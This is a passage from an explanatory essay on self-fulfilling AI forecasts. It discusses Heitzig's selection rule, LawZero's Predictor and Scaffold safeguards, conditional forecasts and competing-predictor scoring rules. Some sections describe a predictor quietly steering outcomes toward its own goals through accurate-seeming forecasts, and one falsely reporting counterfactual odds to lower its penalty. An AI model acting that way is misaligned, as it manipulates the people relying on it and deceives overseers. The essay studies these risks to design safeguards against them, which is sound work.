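The result also depends on the assumption that success is good for everyone. If investors put in more money after reading a confident forecast, they also lose more in the one case in ten where the startup fails. If its success would ruin a competitor, the competitor might prefer the smallest set. The rule then no longer excludes a Pareto improvement, though it may still exclude a large total gain.

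### When the baseline is high

Now suppose that people would give the startup an 85% chance without any prediction, with the rest of the example unchanged. Announcing 85% raises the actual chance slightly, and repeated corrections raise the prediction to 90%. The smallest set now lies between 85% and 90%, and reporting it gives the startup an 88% chance.

| Oracle's report | Chance of success if the baseline is 40% | Chance of success if the baseline is 85% |
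|---|---|---|
| No answer | 40% | 85% |
| The baseline | 31% | 85% |
| The smallest set | 22% | 88% |
| The even-handed set | 41% | 62% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% |

The smallest set leaves the founder 68 percentage points worse off in one case and only 2 in the other, although Heitzig's rule and the available self-consistent answers are the same in both. The even-handed set is better than the smallest set when the baseline is low and worse when it is high, because it always includes the outcomes that people weren't expecting.

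A small difference in the baseline can change the result greatly near the fragile prediction of 80%. With a baseline of 79%, the smallest set extends down to 10%, and reporting it gives the startup a 53% chance. With a baseline of 81%, the set runs from 81% to 90%, and reporting it gives the startup an 86% chance.

The bank example works the other way round because the event is bad. Suppose a range never leads to a result outside those its individual values would lead to. A baseline of 40% then gives a smallest range of 10% to 40%, which includes the calm outcome and excludes the likely run. A baseline of 65% gives a range of 65% to 90%.

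The rule therefore does the most harm when people are already pessimistic, because that is when they would gain most from a prediction that changed their expectations. If Draghi was right that lenders were in a bad equilibrium in 2012, an oracle that followed this rule would have started from their fears. When people are already confident, they have little to gain from letting the oracle choose.

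### Heitzig's replies

Heitzig first replies that the danger comes from letting the predictor choose among self-fulfilling answers, because a capable system might learn to use any such freedom for its own purposes, such as making the world easier to predict. He doesn't object to predictions influencing people, since people consult an oracle in order to be influenced.

The startup example supports him. Under the quadratic scoring rule, the two best answers are 0%, which gives the startup a 5% chance of succeeding, and 100%, which gives it a 95% chance. Both have an expected penalty of 0.05, so training an oracle only for accuracy doesn't favor the answer that helps the founder. If some other goal decided between them, nobody could tell from the oracle's score.

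On a single question, though, the oracle wouldn't have to be very trustworthy to do better than Heitzig's smallest-set rule. With a baseline of 40%, the rule would give the startup an average chance of 22%, while an oracle that announced 90% one time in five and 10% otherwise would give it 26%. A public coin toss between the two announcements would give it 50% and leave the oracle no more discretion than the rule does. With a baseline of 85%, the same coin toss would be much worse than the rule. The case for the rule is stronger when a system answers many questions and its choices could add up to harm that wouldn't be visible in any single answer.

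Heitzig also defends leaving out 80% and 90%, because someone who starts from the baseline and keeps correcting her forecast won't reach them. This describes well where gradual correction leads, but an oracle that everyone trusts can announce 90% straight away and be correct. His reply explains why the smallest set omits the good outcome, but it doesn't give the founder a reason to be content with that.

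He rejects the seemingly natural repair of reporting the range from the baseline to the nearest stable self-consistent prediction. With a baseline of 60%, the nearest one is 90%, but repeated correction leads to 10%, so announcing the range might push people towards an outcome outside it. He adds that choosing the nearest prediction serves some outside objective, and so brings back the discretion he wants to remove.

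Heitzig's own proposal still leaves some discretion to the designer. He calls the choice between the smallest and the even-handed set "a real modelling decision" and leaves open which principle is better. Both principles treat success and failure alike, so neither can reflect the founder's interests. A designer who knew that baselines were usually pessimistic might prefer the even-handed set, but she would be choosing it for its consequences. A related LawZero design, which Heitzig discusses, leaves such selections to audited criteria outside the predictor.

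Another of his open questions concerns the reaction function. The oracle makes only one announcement and sees only one result, so it never observes what other announcements would have led to. An oracle that reported 10% to 40% would see what happened to the startup after that report, but would get no evidence about whether 90% would have come true. Fornasiere and colleagues also describe accurately evaluating such hypothetical answers as an open problem. An oracle that always followed the rule could therefore pass up good outcomes for years without anyone being able to measure the loss.

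## Leaving the choice of outcome to people or to a published rule

Heitzig's smallest-set rule leaves the founder with a 22% chance of success because it doesn't allow the predictor to choose the forecast that would have given her a 90% chance. The designers could make that choice instead by publishing a rule for selecting among self-consistent predictions, or the predictor could describe what would follow from each possible decision and let people choose.

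### Moving the choice out of the predictor

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides LawZero's Scientist AI into the Predictor, which estimates probabilities, and the Scaffold, which is code that decides what to publish.

The Predictor treats its own published answer as an intervention, something set from outside, and not as evidence. A newspaper's announcement of a 90% chance of a run doesn't put bad loans on the bank's books, though a depositor who sees it might infer that the newspaper has found some. So when the Predictor considers that announcement, it changes its estimate of what depositors will do next but not its estimate of the loans.

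A published prediction q has to satisfy the condition

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q))

Here Q is the Predictor's estimate of the probability that y will happen given the information x, Q̃ is the published answer, and "do" means that the Scaffold sets that answer to q. This is the same self-consistency condition as before, except that it depends on the Predictor's estimate of how people will react, which may be wrong. For the bank, 10%, 60% and 90% all satisfy the condition if that estimate is right. When no prediction satisfies it, the Scaffold can publish one that comes close.

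Bengio and colleagues require the Scaffold to follow "explicit, audited criteria" in every choice it makes, including whether to publish anything and which of several self-consistent predictions to choose. They list as acceptable criteria the Predictor's training objective, its calibration on past data, how nearly a prediction satisfies the condition above, fixed sets of tests, and the Predictor's own estimates of harm. Their example of using harm estimates is to prefer the self-consistent prediction with the lower probability of a harmful event named by the designers.

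Most of these criteria can't distinguish 10% from 90%, because both satisfy the condition exactly and the Predictor's record on past data is the same whichever one the Scaffold publishes. The harm estimates are an exception. The list has no criterion about benefits, but it is open-ended, so designers could add one.

The division exists because training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after publication. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the danger with a marker that moves one step left or right at a time. If the predictor announces a chance between 25% and 75% that the marker will move right, that becomes the actual chance, so any announcement in that range is self-consistent. A predictor with the goal of bringing the marker to +10 could announce 75% whenever the marker was to the left of +10 and 25% whenever it was to the right, and every forecast would be correct.

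To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues require a training process that stays the same if equally likely futures swap places. A Predictor with the same symmetry can't favour +10, because it would have to pull the marker just as hard towards −10. It could still pull the marker towards 0, which is its own mirror image. Errors in a partly trained Predictor can also break the symmetry, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their requirement is hard to check from a system's behaviour.

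The Scaffold still has to announce a number at every step. If the designers named −10 as the harmful place, it would announce 75% each time, and the marker would drift right by an average of half a step each time. This also steers the marker, but an auditor can read the rule that causes it.

### When less harm means less benefit

The harm criterion works well for the bank if the designers name a run as the harmful event. The Scaffold then announces 10%, and depositors get the calm outcome that Heitzig's rule can miss.

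The founder's startup is a harder test. Suppose investors put in 1 million in total if they read a forecast of 10%, 8 million if they read 80%, and 10 million if they read 90%. The Scaffold's choice then depends on which event the designers have named:

| Harmful event | Its chance if the forecast is 10% | If it is 80% | If it is 90% | The Scaffold announces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The startup fails | 90% | 20% | 10% | 90% |
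| Investors lose more than 5 million | 0% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Fire destroys the office | 1% | 1% | 1% | No preference |

If the designers count failure as harm, the founder gets the good outcome. If they count large losses instead, the Scaffold selects the outcome in which the startup raises only 1 million and probably fails, because investors who put in 1 million can't lose 5 million. The designers can therefore use the harm criterion to select a benefit only if they have described its absence as a harm.

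They probably wouldn't do that for every startup. Bengio and colleagues' examples of harmful events include an AI system escaping human oversight, a dangerous concentration of resources, and severe damage to the mental health of many users. Ordinary forecasts about startups usually wouldn't change the chance of such events. The Scaffold would then need another criterion, which might not include the founder's interests.

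A second safeguard, the Guardrail, compares publishing a prediction with saying nothing. It withholds any prediction that would raise the log-odds of the harmful event (the logarithm of the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) by more than a set amount, and it counts reductions as zero. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and the chance of a run is 40% if the predictor says nothing. Announcing 60% raises the log-odds by 0.8 and announcing 90% raises them by 2.6, so the Guardrail blocks both and allows 10%. But if the chance would have been 95% anyway, it allows all three, because even the 90% forecast makes a run slightly less likely than saying nothing. The Guardrail alone therefore can't be relied on to prevent a run when depositors are already frightened, so the Scaffold also has to compare the self-consistent predictions with one another.

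Bengio and colleagues assume that saying nothing is the cautious choice, and they leave for separate analysis the cases where silence is risky. One such case is when a bank's depositors are about to run.

Bengio and colleagues' main safety result also gives limited reassurance here, because it concerns harms that require many coordinated errors. In their example, a Predictor supervising a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000, though they stress that these figures are only illustrative. A bank run might need just one bad announcement. The guarantee also excludes honest mistakes. If the Predictor misjudges how depositors will react to a forecast of 10%, the Scaffold will publish that forecast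 for a good reason and still be wrong. To improve such estimates, they suggest setting up small artificial situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data.

### Forecasts for each possible decision

People could also choose the outcome themselves if the predictor told them what each decision would lead to. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* illustrates this with Covid-19. Suppose officials order social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%, and distancing always prevents the outbreak. A forecast of 80% would then prevent the outbreak, while a forecast of 30% would lead to one because nobody would keep their distance. No single forecast can be correct, but the forecaster can correctly say that there will be an outbreak without distancing and none with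 it. Both statements are true whatever the officials do, so the officials can use them to choose the outcome they want.

Such a forecast is forecast-invariant, meaning that once people have made the decision, the chance of the outcome does not depend on the announced forecast. Each decision therefore has exactly one correct forecast, so the predictor has no self-fulfilling answers to choose among. The paper proves that if we know only which variables can affect which, we can be sure a correct forecast exists only when the announcement can't affect the outcome except through the decision.

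For the bank, the relevant decision might be a finance minister's choice whether to guarantee deposits. Suppose the predictor tells her privately that the chance of a run is 2% if she guarantees them and 40% if she doesn't. Depositors never see the forecast, so it can affect them only through her decision. If a run would cost 20 and the guarantee would cost 3 by encouraging banks to take risks, she compares

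with a guarantee: 3 + 0.02 × 20 = 3.4

without a guarantee: 0.40 × 20 = 8

The minister guarantees the deposits, and the expected cost falls from 8 to 3.4 without the predictor choosing anything. It could have fallen to 2 if the predictor had publicly announced a 10% chance of a run and depositors had believed it. The private forecast can't produce that outcome because it informs the minister but doesn't reassure depositors.

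### When no one person can choose

Now suppose that the forecast is public. The part about a guarantee is still forecast-invariant, because insured depositors have no reason to run whatever they read. But without a guarantee, depositors react to the forecast itself, so 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent again:

| Forecast chance of a run without a guarantee | Expected cost without a guarantee | Expected cost with a guarantee | The minister |
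|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 3.4 | does nothing |
| 60% | 12 | 3.4 | guarantees deposits |
| 90% | 18 | 3.4 | guarantees deposits |

The predictor's choice among these answers now determines whether there is a guarantee. If it announces 90%, the minister acts and nobody finds out whether 90% was right. Still, the minister's power to act limits the damage. A bad choice by the predictor makes the outcome worse by 1.4, the difference between 3.4 and 2, but without her it could make the outcome worse by 16.

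The predictor could restore forecast-invariance by making its forecast conditional on what depositors believe. It might predict that there will probably be no run if most depositors expect calm, and probably a run if most expect one. This is correct, but no depositor can decide what the others will believe. Ana and Ben had the same difficulty with their joint project.

Conditional forecasts therefore work best when someone, such as a minister or a central banker like Draghi, can carry out the condition. Sometimes people can also turn a shared belief into a decision. For example, the founder's investors could sign a contract that commits each to invest if enough others sign. The predictor could then forecast the startup's chances with and without the contract. An investor who signs doesn't have to trust the others' optimism, because she keeps her money if too few sign.

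The paper acknowledges that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice. In this example, the minister would have to keep the forecast secret, and a leak would bring back the self-fulfilling answers.

### Making honest forecasts pay

Even when one person decides, training a predictor for accuracy may reward it for misleading them. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. One kind of patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it.

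Under the quadratic rule, a predictor that announces 90% gets a penalty of 0.65, because the patient receives extra care and will probably live. If it announces exactly 70%, the patient gets no extra care and will probably die, and the penalty is 0.13, the lowest possible for any single forecast.

Asking for conditional forecasts doesn't remove the problem. An honest predictor would put the patient's chance of dying at 90% without extra care and 20% with it. The unit would treat her, and the expected penalty would be 0.16. But the predictor could falsely claim that she has a 95% chance of dying with extra care. The unit would then see no point in treating her. Her chance of dying would be 90%, as forecast, and the expected penalty would be only 0.09. Nobody would test the false claim, because it concerns a treatment she never received.

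Hudson uses two predictors and scores each one by how much better it does than the other. If both are honest, they get the same penalty whichever treatment the unit chooses, so neither gains by steering the unit towards the easier case. Suppose one falsely forecasts 95% while the other honestly forecasts 20%. If the unit acts on the more hopeful forecast for each treatment, it treats the patient. The false forecast then has an expected penalty of 0.72 and the honest one 0.16, so the dishonest predictor loses by 0.56.

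Hudson proves that in every equilibrium under this rule, the decision-maker takes the action she would have chosen with full information, and both predictors are honest about that action. They may still be somewhat inaccurate about the actions she doesn't take. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of competition can achieve this result, and concludes that such honesty is unlikely to arise by accident.

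The proofs assume that both predictors know the true probabilities. In a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, predictors that didn't compete became more accurate about the actions taken but less accurate overall, and users' results stopped improving early. When predictors competed, both accuracy and users' results kept improving, even if the two predictors disagreed slightly. Hudson hasn't yet tested the method on real data.

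Each decision also has to be described in detail, because the predictor could influence whatever the description leaves open. In Hudson's example, a diner asks how much she would enjoy each nearby restaurant, and the predictor could still influence what she orders there. Similarly, "if the minister guarantees deposits" doesn't specify how large the guarantee is or how long it lasts. More detail means more options, but the decision-maker can compare one half of them with the other, keep the better half, and repeat, so about ten comparisons are enough for a thousand options.

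A different remedy is to remove the reward for predictability from the score. The quadratic penalty has two parts, the squared error in the announced probability and an amount that depends only on how uncertain the outcome is. The conditional-forecast paper estimates the second part and subtracts it. In the bank example, announcing 100% would then score worse than announcing 10%. Estimating the second part requires several cases under the same forecast and decision, which a hospital may have but a minister facing one bank does not.

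None of these scores would favour the calm outcome over the run. Two competing predictors score zero whether they agree on 10% and the result is 10%, or agree on 90% and the result is 90%. With the uncertainty removed, the penalty is also zero in both cases. These methods stop a predictor from exaggerating, but if it has several honest answers, the choice among them has to be made another way.

### Accurate predictions of poor outcomes

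Machine-learning researchers distinguish two standards for a predictor that affects what it predicts. It is performatively stable if no alternative would have more accurately predicted the outcomes that followed its own predictions. It is performatively optimal if no alternative would do better when each is judged by the outcomes it would itself have produced. The bank forecast of 90% is stable, because a run does have a 90% chance and no other number fits that chance better, but it isn't optimal.

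In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a stable predictor can be as far from optimal as possible. Suppose a school's forecasts of whether students will pass an exam always come true, because teachers give more help to students with better forecasts. The school forecasts 50% for everyone, and half of them pass. An auditor who sorted the students by age, sex or earlier marks would find no group for which 50% was wrong. But the forecasts don't help predict which students will pass, and the expected penalty, 0.25, is the highest possible for a correct forecast. If the school had announced 100% for everyone, all would have passed and the penalty would have been zero.

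Perdomo measures performance by accuracy, not welfare. A forecast of 0% for everyone would also have come true with a penalty of zero, and all the students would have failed. Optimising for accuracy can move a predictor away from a poor equilibrium without moving it towards one that is good for people.

Perdomo also shows that accurate predictions are surprisingly easy to find. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because people would react to them. Perdomo proves that existing algorithms can learn well-calibrated forecasts however people react, even if a tiny change in the forecast causes a large jump in the outcome. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, much as in ordinary machine learning. But these algorithms lead to stability, not optimality, so better calibration methods won't by themselves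 improve outcomes.

Designers could instead choose a goal that refers to the outcome directly. Perdomo notes that the same mathematics allows this. For the bank, the goals compare as follows:

| Goal | Forecast chance of a run | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | 10%, 60% or 90% | Same as the forecast |
| Optimal accuracy | 100% | 94.6% |
| As few runs as possible | About 1% | 8.1% |
| As few runs as possible, with a self-consistent forecast | 10% | 10% |

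The predictor would reduce runs most by understating the risk. If its designers require self-consistent forecasts instead, the chance of a run rises by about 2 percentage points, but depositors get a forecast they can rely on.

### Objections to choosing forecasts for their effects

The designers of such a system have to decide whose welfare counts, and preventing runs isn't always good for depositors. Suppose a bank owes depositors 100 and its loans are worth only 90. If it closes today, every depositor gets back 90% of her money. If a reassuring forecast keeps it open for another year, it loses 10 more, and depositors owed 30 withdraw in full. That leaves 50 to cover the remaining 70 in deposits, so those who withdraw early gain at the expense of those who stay, who get back only 71%.

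A published rule could avoid this by favouring a forecast only when it would make nobody worse off ex ante. The system would then need to estimate how each group would fare, and in many cases no forecast would qualify. The rule could still select the 10% forecast for a sound bank, where everyone gains from calm.

Manipulation is another danger. One way to get useful forecasts, which Hudson attributes to Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, is to pay the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the decision-maker. This gives the forecaster an incentive to help the minister make the best decision, but not to forecast accurately. It could tell her that the chance of a run with a guarantee is 0% when it is really 2%, since she would guarantee the deposits either way.

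*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* corrects this by adding a small bonus for accuracy. In the minister's private example, her two options cost 3.4 and 8, a difference of 4.6. If the bonus is never worth more than 4, the forecaster can't gain by pushing her into the worse decision, and it does best by giving the true chance for the better one. But she must be able to state what she values, which Hudson points out is often difficult. The scheme can also fail if the forecaster can change her goals or what she reports about the results. For example, a forecaster paid for low costs could profit by persuading her to record them as lower than they were.

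People may also stop trusting forecasts if they know someone chose them for their effects. Suppose the chance of a run would be 40% without a forecast, and depositors now give the forecast only half the weight they used to. An announcement of 10% then leads to a 25% chance of a run, halfway between 10% and 40%, so the forecast is no longer correct. The only self-consistent forecast is about 35%. Distrust therefore removes the predictor's power either to calm depositors or to frighten them into a likely run.

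Depositors can know the rule and still trust the predictor. Each of them cares about whether there will be a run, and they can check the predictor's record on that across many banks. If it publishes only self-consistent forecasts, and runs follow about one in ten of its 10% forecasts, they will find it accurate. A predictor that announced 1% when the true chance was 8% would fail the same check. Draghi also spoke openly to change what lenders expected, and bond yields fell. Unlike a predictor, which has only its record, he could back his words with the ECB's money.

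### Do people coordinate on forecasts?

All of this assumes that people respond to public forecasts, and there is little evidence of this outside the laboratory. In *Price as Focal Point*, Nechepurenko (2026) argues that prediction markets can coordinate behaviour as well as forecast it. In these markets, people bet on events and the prices serve as probabilities. A donor who privately doubts a candidate may do nothing, but when the candidate's market price falls, she knows that other donors have seen it too.

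Nechepurenko, who works at a company in Dubai, examines how the price of a bet on Donald Trump winning the 2024 US presidential election moved on the betting site Polymarket after three events:

| Event | Immediate change, in percentage points | Change after four hours | Predicted social effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's debate with Trump | +11.1 | +2.0 | Weak |
| Attempt to assassinate Trump | +10.9 | +10.9 | Strong |
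| Biden's withdrawal | −3.9 | −2.0 | Weak |

The predictions in the last column come from an index that is higher when a price change lasts, when most traders bet in the same direction, and when no small group dominates the betting. Nechepurenko notes that one-sided betting can also be a sign of manipulation in a market with few traders. He had no direct figures on how concentrated the betting was and assumed a moderate level for all three events. The study also doesn't measure whether donors, journalists or voters changed their behaviour afterwards, so it can't show that the predictions were right.

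Nechepurenko cites David Rothschild and Neil Malhotra, who found that public forecasts have mixed effects that people often overstate. The effects seem to be stronger on donors, party officials and journalists than on ordinary voters. Nechepurenko writes that none of the earlier research establishes a universal self-fulfilling mechanism.

People may also coordinate on a poor forecast. Nechepurenko reports a comparison by Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang in which the most visible market of the 2024 election was also the least accurate. An AI predictor could likewise become the one everybody watches because it is famous or easy to quote. It would then have the power to select an outcome before anyone had established that its forecasts were correct.
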